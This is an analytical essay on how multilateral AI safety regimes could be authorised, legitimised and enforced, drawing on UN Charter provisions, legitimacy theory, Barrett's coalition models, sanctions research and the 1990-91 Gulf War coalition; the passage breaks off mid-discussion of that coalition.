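# Legitimacy, authorisation and enforcement of multilateral AI safety regimes

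## What it means to authorise a regime, and what makes it legitimate

A multilateral AI safety regime is a set of rules on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that several states agree to and enforce together. Nuclear inspection and the ban on chemical weapons are older regimes of the same general kind, and an AI regime would most likely use or imitate their legal arrangements, which establish who can bind whom. Whether states comply depends partly on whether they think the body giving the orders has the right to do so, which is harder to determine.

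Discussions of such a regime usually begin by asking who may "sanction" it, but the word has two nearly opposite meanings. It can mean to approve, as in sanctioning a blockade, or to punish, as in sanctioning a government. A plainer verb for the first meaning is *authorise*, which means to approve a regime or an enforcement action and so give it legal or political standing. A plainer noun for the second is *penalty*, a cost that others impose on a rule-breaker, such as a trade ban. The United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, does not use the word "sanction". It refers instead to "measures not involving the use of armed force", now commonly called economic sanctions.

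Three questions remain. The first is who authorises the regime. The second is who manages it from day to day, inspecting, setting standards and judging compliance, and whether that has to be the same body. A council of ambassadors can vote to create an inspection system even if none of its members can understand a test report. The third is whether a triggering event would bring together the enforcing coalition, the states that take on the burden of making others comply. A triggering event is a sudden attack, accident or discovery that prompts states to act, and it might instead set the coalition's members quarrelling over blame.

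### What a regime is, and what one for AI would regulate

Political scientists usually start from Krasner's (1982) definition in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, which describes regimes as sets of "implicit or explicit principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures" on which actors' expectations converge in a given area of international relations. Implicit principles count, so a regime can exist without a treaty. A treaty that governments sign but do not expect one another to keep does not meet the definition.

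For example, governments might share the principle that a sufficiently capable AI system can do damage far outside the country that built it. The norm that follows would be that states have a duty to warn one another. A rule would set a more exact requirement, such as that no developer may release a model above a stated level of ability before outside testers have examined it. The decision-making procedure would determine who judges whether a developer broke the rule, and by what vote.

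Krasner sorted scholars' views on how much regimes matter into three groups. Conventional structural theorists, who explain world politics by the distribution of power, think regimes are ineffectual at best. Writers in the tradition of the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius see them as an integral part of international life. A middle group thinks they matter only under restrictive conditions. The middle view is the most useful here because it replaces a general argument about regimes with a search for the conditions under which they matter.

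An AI safety regime would mainly cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because that frontier moves, the rules would probably be tied to capability thresholds, which are defined levels of ability at which agreed duties begin. A regime could also cover the specialised chips and large data centres used to train and run the models. These are easier to inspect than the models themselves, which are files that anyone who holds them can copy. The regime would also cover the tests that developers or outside evaluators run for dangerous abilities, and incident reports, in which a developer or government tells the other parties that a system has caused harm or escaped its controls. All of this needs verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement or technical means that parties keep the rules, and inspectors need permission to enter the sites they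 check.

### What each candidate body can do in law

A regime could get its standing from the UN Security Council, the UN General Assembly, a regional organisation, the parties to a treaty, or an informal group of states.

On paper, the Security Council has by far the strongest authority. Under Article 24 of the Charter, UN members give it "primary responsibility" for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. To use its coercive powers under Chapter VII, the Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then use Article 41 to order a complete or partial break in trade, transport and communications, which would presumably include data links. Article 42 allows force if the Council considers that such measures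 "would be inadequate" or have proved so, so it need not try them first. Article 39 does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council could apply the phrase to a dangerous AI system, though any of its members could disagree.

A Chapter VII decision also overrides objections based on other treaties or domestic jurisdiction. Article 103 makes obligations under the Charter prevail over those in any other international agreement, so a Council ban on chip exports would take precedence over a trade treaty. Article 2 bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it exempts enforcement under Chapter VII. A government therefore could not reject such a decision on the ground that its data centres are a domestic matter. The Council has at times imposed general duties on all states instead of responding to a single crisis, and this use of its powers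 remains contentious.

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter limits the Security Council's power to enforce AI rules. A decision of substance needs nine of the fifteen votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members": China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In practice, an abstention does not block a decision. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto penalties against itself. The United States and China both have vetoes and leading AI developers. As long as they do, the Council can enforce AI rules against almost any state except these two, which matter most.

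The Council has no army or inspectorate of its own by default. Article 43 envisaged agreements under which members would place forces at its disposal, but members never concluded them. The Council instead authorises states that volunteer to act. Under Article 48, it can decide whether all members or only some carry out a decision, and they may work through other international agencies. Article 29 lets the Council create subsidiary organs. The Charter therefore allows one body to authorise a regime and another to manage it. Article 50 gives states that lose money by complying a right to consult the Council about their economic problems, but it doesn't promise compensation.

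The General Assembly, in which every member has one vote, has the widest membership but much weaker powers than the Security Council. It can discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations. Recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling, unless the Council asks for one, and Article 11 requires it to refer any question of peace and security that calls for action to the Council. It can, however, create subsidiary organs, approve the UN's budget and apportion the cost among members. Two-thirds of the Assembly could therefore found an AI inspectorate and pay for it, but could not oblige any state to let the inspectors in.

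In 1950, with the Soviet Union vetoing Council action during the Korean War, the UN General Assembly tried to stretch these limits by adopting *Uniting for peace* by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. Under the resolution, if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from exercising its primary responsibility, the Assembly takes up the matter at once and may recommend collective measures. Any seven of the Council's then eleven members, or a majority of all UN members, could call an emergency session within 24 hours. The Assembly may recommend armed force for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but not for a threat to the peace. A state that trains a model its neighbours consider dangerous would look like a threat at most. The resolution also created a Peace Observation Commission to report from areas of tension, but the Assembly could send it into a country only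 at that country's invitation or with its consent.

*Uniting for Peace*, a retrospective published in *Die Friedens-Warte* fifty years after the resolution of that name, found that the resolution had in practice served mainly as the legal basis for calling emergency sessions of the General Assembly. The NATO states did not seek the Assembly's authorisation before their air campaign over Kosovo.

Article 52 of the UN Charter lets regional organisations such as the African Union handle matters of peace and security that suit regional action. Under Article 53, the Security Council may use them for enforcement, but they may not take enforcement action without its authorisation, except under an obsolete provision on enemy states of the Second World War. A regional organisation therefore cannot itself authorise the use of force. The Charter does not define "enforcement action", and lawyers have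 argued over whether a regional trade ban counts. A regional organisation also has a separate power over its own members, which comes from the treaty by which they joined it.

Any group of states can bind themselves by treaty, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, or non-party, without that state's consent. The legal commentary *Article 34* grounds the rule in the sovereignty and independence of states and describes it as the negative side of the principle that parties must keep their agreements. A non-party with a frontier AI developer on its territory can therefore free-ride, benefiting from the safety that comes from others' restraint while its own developer continues its work. The parties may refuse to sell chips to that state, as far as their other treaties allow.

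The rule that a treaty binds only its parties is not absolute. A non-party can agree to take on an obligation, and a rule in a treaty can become binding on non-parties as customary international law. The Security Council can also impose the substance of a treaty on UN members that refused to sign it, because nearly every state has consented to the UN Charter, including the duty in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions.

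Informal groups of states, such as the G7, cannot legally bind anyone, so their members act through domestic law. Each member licenses its own exports and regulates the developers on its own territory, and the group coordinates these measures. This is quick, and no outsider can veto it. But the group's approval carries only political weight, which is enough for a common export policy but not for a blockade.

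States can use force in self-defence without authorisation from any body. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and states that rely on it must report to the Council immediately. Whether a cyberattack by AI systems could count as an armed attack is debatable, but on the article's wording, training a model does not.

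### Four accounts of legitimacy

Someone who calls a regime legitimate may be making any of four claims. The first is legal, that the right body acted within its powers and by the required vote. The second is procedural, that those affected by the rules had a hearing and the body gave its reasons in public. The third is about results, that the regime delivers something worth having that states could not get without it. The fourth is about perceived legitimacy, that states or publics believe a body has the right to rule, whether or not the belief is well founded.

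Thomas (2013), in a working paper on how international lawyers use the term, similarly divides legitimacy into legal, moral and social kinds. Procedure and results fit most naturally under moral legitimacy. Thomas also separates a claim's object (roughly, what is legitimate), subject (in whose eyes) and basis (on what ground), and blames much of the confusion in these debates on writers who blur them. For AI, the object could be a treaty, an inspectorate or a single strike on a data centre, and a government might accept the treaty but reject the strike.

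If Hurd (1999) is right, whether states follow a regime's rules depends mostly on whether they believe it is legitimate. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, he asks why states follow rules when no world government enforces them. They may fear punishment, see the rule as serving their own interest, or believe that the rule, or the body behind it, deserves obedience. Hurd uses "legitimacy" only for this last belief, whether or not the rule is just.

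Each motive has drawbacks. A system that relies on coercion spends heavily on surveillance and enforcement, and gets little compliance when the enforcer is not looking. It also breeds resentment, so each use of force makes voluntary compliance less likely the next time. Self-interested members keep recalculating and leave when they find something better. A state that has internalised a rule follows it out of habit and deliberates only before breaking it. Hurd therefore expects legitimacy to save on enforcement in the long run, though he grants that it costs more at first. Legitimacy can also weaken the temptation to free-ride, because members come to want cooperation individually. These advantages matter a good deal for AI, since developers can do much of their work where no inspector is looking.

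The argument is stronger than the evidence for it. Compliance looks the same from outside whatever the motive, and leaders' accounts of their own motives are suspect. Hurd considers five methods of telling the motives apart and concedes that none is conclusive. His worked example is the norm of sovereign non-intervention, not obedience to the Security Council. He argues that coercion and self-interest are as hard to prove as belief in legitimacy, so neither should be assumed by default. That seems right, and it is a reason to look for evidence of such belief, but it does not show that any state has deferred to the Council because it believed the Council was legitimate. One of his methods, which suits case studies well, is to check whether other centres of power come to the aid of an institution under threat, and then ask what they stood to gain.

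Hurd leaves open whether a body deserves the deference it gets. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) address this in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, arguing that an institution has the right to rule when its agents are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and when those subject to the rules have moral reasons, independent of whether they approve of each rule, to follow them or at least not interfere. They deliberately set a standard lower than justice because states disagree about what justice requires, and if each supported only the institutions it thought fully just, none would get enough support to work.

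They first reject three simpler standards. Legal pedigree, meaning creation by the consent of states, fails because many consenting governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. They answer the objection that a consent rule protects weak states from strong ones by arguing that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions, and that requiring everyone's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democratic states is a better standard but insufficient, because a small democracy with no practical choice but to join has hardly consented freely, and long chains of delegation separate international officials from voters. The third standard, global democracy, would need a global public, which does not exist.

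What Buchanan and Keohane put in place of these they call the Complex Standard:

- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should give their ongoing consent. This is a strong presumption, and a few may dissent.
- The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly better, and must keep to its own procedures and goals. The authors call this last condition institutional integrity.
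- Outsiders such as legislatures and campaign groups must be able to get the information they need to check all this, and to challenge the terms on which the institution answers for itself.

The more conditions in the second group an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, though it does not have to meet them all.

Two parts of the standard are hard to apply to AI. Only the consent of democracies counts under the standard, so a regime on frontier models could meet the first condition without China. But it would then leave out some of the leading developers and might struggle to deliver the benefit that the second condition requires. Openness is also difficult because inspectors who learn how to defeat a model's safeguards cannot publish what they know. Buchanan and Keohane treat transparency as a very strong presumption that circumstances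 can rebut, and they accept that bargaining in public encourages posturing. But they also hold that an institution is presumptively illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to let outsiders check its work without revealing what it had found.

Buchanan and Keohane use the Oil-for-Food Programme to show how a body can pass one test of legitimacy and fail another. In the 1990s, while Iraq was under UN trade sanctions, the programme allowed its government to sell oil under strict controls and buy food with the proceeds. The programme was lawful because the Security Council had authorised it. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. But the programme failed on integrity. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to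 Saddam Hussein and his circle. For Buchanan and Keohane, the most damning charge is that neither the Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own accountability procedures. Although the failure lay in how officials managed the programme, it also raised doubts about the Council that had authorised it.

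## When coalitions hold together, in models and in evidence

Even after the Security Council or a treaty conference has authorised a regime on frontier AI, governments still have to enforce it by restraining their own developers and ending chip sales to states that refuse to join, and each government would rather leave this to the others. Economists have studied this problem mostly through environmental treaties. Their results apply to AI to the extent that restraint, like clean air, benefits every state whether or not it has joined.

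### A treaty that has to enforce itself

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states. The treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) reduces the problem to an all-or-nothing choice that needs very little mathematics.

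Suppose there are N equal states, and each either restrains its AI developers or does not. A state that restrains them loses c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. Because b is smaller than c, no state restrains its developers on its own. If k states do so together, each of them gains kb − c, and each of the others gains kb, which is c more.

In the model, states first decide whether to join an agreement, and the members then decide together whether to carry it out. They do so only if they benefit as a group, which means that kb must be at least c, where k is the number of members, b is the benefit each member gets from one member's contribution, and c is the cost of making that contribution. The size of the stable coalition is therefore the smallest whole number at or above c/b.

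With twenty states, c = 3.5 and b = 1, three members would each lose 0.5, so they would not act. Four members would each gain 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would stop acting and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.5 to zero, so no member leaves. A fifth state would gain 4 by staying out but only 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. The coalition therefore stops at four members, who gain 0.5 each, while the sixteen outsiders gain 4 each. If all twenty took part, every state would gain 16.5.

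Twenty states cannot credibly threaten to abandon restraint together if one of them cheats. The threat would deter cheating if it were believed, since no single state would want to trigger the collapse. But when one state defects, each of the other nineteen loses only 1, and by carrying out the threat each would lose the 15.5 it still has, so they would continue their restraint. Diplomats can always renegotiate, so a threat is credible only if the states that have to carry it out would still want to when the time came. Barrett calls this requirement collective rationality. Among four states the threat is believable, because once one defects, the other three are losing by their restraint anyway.

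Barrett finds, discouragingly, that large coalitions form when there is little to gain from them. In one of his examples, 150 countries can sustain full cooperation when each gives up 149 units of benefit by showing restraint, and its restraint gives every country, itself included, 1 unit. If all of them cooperate, each ends up ahead by 1. When cooperation would bring large gains, a few states can benefit from restraint even if no others join, and the rest can share the benefits without restraining themselves.

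This result does not depend on countries facing an all-or-nothing choice. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a version in which ten countries choose how much pollution to cut. When a member leaves, the others cut less but do not stop. The stable coalition has three members, who earn 4,600 each, while the outsiders earn 6,200 each. Together the ten earn 57,200, compared with 38,000 without a treaty and 200,000 under full cooperation. The remaining members' smaller cuts punish the leaver, but they also hurt the coalition itself, as *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* points out in applying the same theory to infectious disease. The size of the stable coalition does depend on the formulas used. The FAO chapter lists others that produce coalitions ranging from no members to all the countries, and under some conditions a large coalition can be stable even when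 the gains from cooperation are large.

### Penalties on outsiders

The model can also include a penalty p that members impose on any state that stays out, such as a tariff, a ban on chip sales or a place on a public blacklist. If all twenty states have joined, one that leaves avoids the 3.5 cost of restraint but loses the benefit of 1 from its own restraint and incurs p. It stays if p is at least c − b, which here is 2.5. The penalty can be smaller than the cost of restraint because the state also benefits from its own restraint. If the threat works, members never have to impose the penalty.

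This assumes that the penalty costs nothing to impose and that enough states impose it. A chip ban by three small countries, for example, would do little harm. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, finds that a credible threat to restrict trade may sustain full cooperation if it comes with a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only once a stated number of countries have joined. The clause coordinates governments that would join if they expected others to.

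The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best real example. It bans trade between parties and non-parties in these chemicals and in products that contain them. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), the parties had never had to impose the trade ban. The threat was credible because imposing it would have served their own interests. Without it, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty. The protocol also paid developing countries' compliance costs, and the problem was unusually easy. Banning the chemicals would benefit every industrial country so much, at so little cost, that each would have wanted to do so even if it acted alone.

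In other treaties, the penalty hurts states that complied. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, let its parties suspend a rule-breaker from trading emission permits. Suspending a large seller would have raised the permit price for buyers, and suspending a large buyer would have lowered it for sellers. Either way, some compliant countries would have lost out and had reason to block the suspension. Kyoto's other penalty required a country that exceeded its emissions limit to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent. But that country also had to agree to its next limit, so it could hold out for one generous enough to cancel the penalty.

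Barrett contrasts this with a dispute over the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002. After the World Trade Organization ruled against them, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due. As an injured party, the European Union could retaliate by itself under trade rules. But safety from dangerous AI, unlike trade, is not a largely bilateral matter.

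A ban on chip exports to non-parties falls between these cases. The exporting country loses sales, which makes the threat less credible. But if it believes the chips would support the AI development it fears, the ban also protects it, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did. The threat's credibility then depends largely on how credible that belief is.

Penalties can also backfire. Eichner and Pethig (2015) model two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and in the damage they suffer from pollution, and find that an embargo on free-riders may be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases an embargo would hold a global agreement together, but the threat is not credible unless some members pay others to support it. *Boon or Bane?* argues that most studies favourable to import tariffs assume that outsiders cannot retaliate with their own tariffs. That assumption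 would be hard to defend for AI, because the most likely outsiders include states that supply minerals, components or markets that the members need.

Barrett adds that severe penalties tend to be less credible, and that they raise the question of who decides what a country ought to do and how harshly to punish it. When Britain brought climate change to the Security Council for debate, many countries without a seat there were angry because they wanted the General Assembly to handle it. Blunt trade restrictions in support of a treaty that outsiders think unfair might only start a trade war. In the model's terms, a penalty is harder to impose when countries don't see it as legitimate.

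### A triggering event in the model

If an accident or attack convinces governments that AI is more dangerous than they thought, the benefit they expect from restraint, b, rises. Suppose b doubles from 1 to 2 while the cost stays at 3.5.

| | Before the event (b = 1) | After the event (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the stable coalition, without penalties | 4 | 2 |
| Gain to each member | 0.5 | 0.5 |
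| Gain to each outsider | 4 | 4 |
| Gain to each state if all twenty take part | 16.5 | 36.5 |
| Smallest penalty that keeps all twenty in | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Without penalties, the alarming event makes the coalition smaller, because two states now find restraint worthwhile between them and the other two can leave and still benefit from their restraint. With penalties, the event helps hold the coalition together, because a state loses more by leaving and a milder threat is enough to keep it in. Such an event therefore helps most when a coalition can already penalise outsiders or can quickly agree on a way to do so. If b rose above 3.5, every state would restrain its developers voluntarily and the treaty would add little.

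The sums are for an event that alarms all twenty states equally. An accident that harms one country may raise b only there. A rival may also conclude from the accident that the technology is more powerful than it had thought, and so worth racing for, which would raise c too.

### Why high compliance may mean little

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, and international lawyers have taken this as evidence that treaties can work without penalties. In *The New Sovereignty*, Chayes and Chayes (1995) argued that states comply because of a general norm that they should, and that treaties rarely grant the power to impose penalties and rarely benefit when they do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that the good record reflects which treaties states choose to sign. In the passage that Barrett quotes, they attribute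 both the high compliance and the lack of enforcement to the fact that "states are avoiding deep cooperation", because they cannot or will not take on the burden of enforcing it.

Depth here means how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If each state gives up 0.8 to follow a rule and gains 1 by doing so, whatever the others do, every state will comply, and the treaty will have changed nothing. Governments would likewise comply fully with an AI agreement that asked them to publish safety guidelines they had already written.

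Climate treaties show the pattern quite well. Barrett notes that nearly every country had joined the UN's framework convention on climate change and that compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require cuts from some of its parties, and in 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent above its target. The United States never joined. Two examples cannot settle the general argument, and some demanding treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol, do get good compliance. But one can learn little from the number of states that comply with a treaty without knowing what it required of them.

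Barrett thinks both sides of this argument underrate free-riding. Even if every state kept its promises, states could still decline to make any, and the coalition in his model would still stop at four members. He adds that "once free-riding has been deterred, compliance enforcement comes free of charge", because a penalty large enough to stop states leaving is also large enough to stop them cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider.

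That last step looks doubtful for AI because it relies on the model's assumption that everyone can see what everyone else does. A state that secretly trained a forbidden AI system would be behaving like an outsider, but it would keep its access to chips and its good reputation, and so avoid the penalty for leaving. The two problems become one only if verification is good enough to expose such a state.

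### Many enforcers or one

For some years, political scientists who studied large collections of cases found that economic sanctions did not work better when more countries took part, although governments that use sanctions usually say they do.

Martin (1992), in *Coercive Cooperation*, asked how a state that wants economic sanctions gets others to join. She combined game theory with a statistical analysis of 99 cases since 1945 and four detailed case studies. The case studies covered the American-led embargo on a Soviet gas pipeline, controls on high-technology exports to the Soviet Union, American measures against Latin American governments over human rights, and British measures against Argentina during the Falklands War. She concluded that credible commitments win cooperation, and that the involvement of international institutions and the leading state's willingness to bear costs itself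 both matter for it.

Martin explains in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (1993) that one state usually takes the lead, and the others are tempted to free-ride on its efforts. The leader tries to bring them in by using threats or side payments to link the matter to something else they care about. Its promise to see the effort through is more convincing if it has already accepted losses of its own.

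Martin was explaining how much states cooperate, not whether the target gives way. In *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, Bapat and Morgan (2009) report an older result that was awkward for policymakers: repeated studies using the familiar data set compiled by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott had found that economic sanctions by a single state worked more often than those by several.

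One explanation starts from Fearon's (1998) distinction, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, between bargaining over the terms of an agreement and enforcing it. Either stage can fail. Statistical tests of coalitions that imposed economic sanctions indicate that the problem was enforcement. The members agreed readily enough, but went back on their promises when they lacked the support of an international organisation. One cause was domestic pressure, since exporters want their customers back. Another was uncertainty about the other members, since a government that expects its partners to resume trade has little reason to hold out. Private firms could also break the embargo by themselves. On this account, a coalition without an organisation's support can do worse than a single determined state.

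Bapat and Morgan then repeated the comparison with newer data, the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions set, and found the opposite, that multilateral measures worked more often than unilateral ones, as policymakers had long said. Their data also supported one of the three theories they tested, that the outcome depends on how many issues are at stake and whether an international institution is involved. When a coalition makes one demand, all its members want the same concession, even if they don't push equally hard for it. When it makes several, the target can concede the point that matters most to some members and leave the others to pursue their demands without them. An institution with a settled procedure can hold the members to a common list of demands.

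The two sets of results conflict on whether many enforcers generally do better than one, but agree that an international organisation helps a coalition. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) investigated why studies in this field contradict one another so often. They suspected that one reason was scholars' neglect of threats. If a target gives way when threatened, no sanctions are imposed, so a list of imposed sanctions misses the success. When they included threats and tried many combinations of variables, international institutions and severe costs to the target were the factors that remained important.

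That is reasonably good evidence for involving an organisation, but not proof. Organisations may mainly support cases that already look promising, while states may assemble large coalitions mainly against stubborn targets. We also can't tell from these statistics what the organisation contributes, because "involvement of an institution" can cover both its approval, which would fit Hurd's account of legitimacy, and the administrative work of recording who has promised what and noticing when someone stops. *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, whose third release contains 1,325 cases from 1950 to 2022, now marks which were unilateral and which multilateral, so there is more data for the comparison.

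For AI, what a coalition demands would matter as much as the number of enforcers. A coalition could demand only that the target let inspectors into its largest data centres. Adding demands about chip smuggling, open publication of models and military use would give the target several ways to divide the coalition.

### What changes when one state can do the damage

Barrett's model assumes that all states are equal, that each cares only about its own gains, and that the benefits of restraint simply add up, but none of these assumptions fits AI well.

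Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) modelled countries that differ in how badly pollution hurts them, and found that these differences did not enlarge the stable coalition, which remained very small where one existed at all. In AI, however, states also differ in how much they can contribute. A coalition of two out of twenty equal states would be a failure, but a coalition of the United States and China would cover most of the leading AI developers.

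Rivalry makes coalitions harder to hold together. In the example, four members gain 0.5 each while the outsiders gain 4. A government that cares only about its own gain accepts this, because 0.5 is better than nothing. A government that fears falling behind one of the outsiders may prefer that nobody exercise restraint, since both would then get zero.

The third assumption matters most. Pollution does damage in proportion to its amount, so nineteen clean countries out of twenty are nearly as good as twenty. But if a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, restraint by nineteen states might be worth almost nothing without the twentieth. This removes the usual temptation to free-ride, because a state that leaves destroys the safety it hoped to enjoy, but only if that state believes its own developers are the danger. Most governments will think theirs are careful. Each holdout also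 has great power to demand payment for joining, because the others' restraint may be worth so little without it.

A danger that arrives all at once can help cooperation if everyone knows where it begins. Suppose the twenty states in the earlier example would each lose 10 in a disaster unless enough of them restrained their developers. If all know that the number needed is fifteen, and exactly fifteen have joined, a member that left would save 3.5 but lose its own benefit of 1 and bring on the disaster, so every member stays. If the number needed could equally well be anything from eleven to twenty, one departure raises the chance of disaster by only a tenth, an expected loss of 1. Including the lost benefit, the member would lose 2 by leaving and save 3.5, so it leaves. On these figures, cooperation holds if the uncertainty spans four numbers or fewer and fails if it spans five.

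Barrett and Dannenberg tested this kind of reasoning in laboratory experiments published in 2012 as *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes experiments of this type, in which each player has a fund of money and can spend some of it on imaginary cuts in emissions. If the group's total is too small to avoid a dangerous threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophic loss. Groups that knew where the threshold was generally avoided crossing it. When its location was uncertain, coordination collapsed and catastrophe was almost certain. Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not have this effect.

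In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line like the one between four and five above. They expected collective action to succeed when uncertainty about the threshold is small and fail when it is large, with a sharp change in between. Their players behaved much as predicted. A modest gain in knowledge could therefore make a great difference near the line but none far from it. Players also contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was no threshold.

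Unlike governments, players in a laboratory have no parliaments, armies or chip industries, and the experimenter tells them truthfully that the threshold exists. Governments disagree about whether there is a point at which AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, let alone where it is. Writing a capability threshold into a treaty would not settle this, because a state that thought the danger began at a much higher level would still be tempted to cross the treaty's threshold. An accident might narrow the disagreement if it showed what a particular level of capability can do, but the experiments give little reason to expect much from an accident that showed only that AI can be dangerous.

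### Focusing events and fading attention

In the model, a triggering event is a change in one number. Political scientists who study how governments choose which problems to address describe such events more fully. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, calls them focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm to a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of them at practically the same time. He studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

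The last part of the definition matters because officials who learn of a problem first, through reports and statistics, can decide how to present it or whether to mention it. When everyone sees oil on a beach on the same evening, officials lose that advantage, and groups that had failed to win change can point to the event as proof that the policy failed. Groups that benefit from existing arrangements answer that it was a freak accident or that somebody else was to blame. Which side prevails depends partly on who is already organised and has a proposal ready. The US Congress had been arguing about oil pollution legislation since the 1970s, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska.

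AI incidents meet some parts of the definition better than others. An attack by AI systems on a company's computers may be sudden and harmful, but the developer often learns of it first and the harm can't be photographed. The victims may also be spread across many countries, with no organisation to represent them.

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by Anthony Downs, not the Downs who wrote on compliance, explains why attention then fades. A problem exists for some time before a dramatic event alarms the public and makes it eager for a quick solution. People then discover what a solution would cost, and that some of them profit from the present state of affairs. Some become discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored, until a new problem displaces the old one. Downs was describing the American public and domestic policy, but governments in a coalition face voters like these,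 and also have budgets and allies to attend to. The coalition that occupied Iraq in 2003 lost members over the following years.

In the model, b falls from 2 back towards 1 as attention fades. Suppose twenty governments agree on a penalty of 1.5 in the month after an accident, when that is enough to keep them all in. Once b is back at 1, a state that leaves saves 3.5 and loses only 2.5, so states begin to leave although nobody has changed the treaty. Negotiators who expect this would set the penalty at 2.5 from the start, while alarmed governments are still willing to accept it. They would also set up the inspectorate and its budget during this period, since Downs observed that institutions founded during a period of enthusiasm often outlast it.

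## Force with and without a Security Council mandate

The United States and its allies went to war in 1991 with the Security Council's authorisation, in 1999 without it, and in 2003 after trying and failing to get it. Many of the same governments had to decide each time whether to join, so the three coalitions are fairly easy to compare.

### Kuwait, 1990–91

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and seized the whole country within hours. This triggering event was unusually clear, because governments did not need inspectors to establish that one UN member had taken over another. The Council condemned the invasion the same day in Resolution 660 (1990), by 14 votes to none, with Yemen not voting. Four days later, it imposed a trade embargo in Resolution 661, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. On 29 November, in Resolution 678 (1990), it authorised states working with Kuwait to use "all necessary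 means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Cuba and Yemen voted against and China abstained. According to a chronology in the Los Angeles Times, every member of the Council understood "all necessary means" to permit a military strike.

The coalition was less willing to fight than the early votes suggest. *Coercion Through IOs* (Thompson, 2006), a study of why powerful states work through international organisations, describes how hesitant most of the coalition's eventual members were. King Fahd of Saudi Arabia, the country most likely to be attacked next, at first strenuously resisted American help. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, insisted until the end of October that force was unacceptable. By November, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European and Arab member of the coalition except Britain had made Council approval a condition of supporting an attack.

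The United States gave up time and freedom of action to get that approval. American and British warships could have enforced the embargo from the start, but for weeks they let ships through while the Soviet Union held up a resolution allowing force. The Americans wanted it to permit "minimum use of force", which could have meant almost anything. China, France and the Soviet Union insisted on measures "commensurate to the specific circumstances". James Baker, the US Secretary of State, spent most of November offering concessions and side payments before that month's vote. The Soviet Union asked for a deadline of 31 January, and the date adopted, 15 January, was a French compromise.

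The Security Council authorised the Gulf War but had no part in running it. In Resolution 678, it set the aim and the deadline, left the method open, and asked states only to keep it "regularly informed". The United States managed the campaign. An American general commanded the Western forces and a Saudi prince the Arab ones, and none of them fought under a UN commander.

Most of the troops and equipment were American too, though nearly forty countries sent personnel. The money came largely from other countries, and Thompson puts their contributions to the United States at $54 billion, including $16.8 billion from Saudi Arabia, $16.1 billion from Kuwait, $10 billion from Japan, $6.5 billion from Germany and $4.1 billion from the United Arab Emirates. Japan and Germany faced constitutional barriers to fighting, and their governments justified the payments at home by pointing to the UN. States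 that lost trade through the embargo could also ask for help under Article 50 of the Charter. GulfLINK (1996), a US Defense Department archive, lists a unanimous Council vote on such requests in September 1990.

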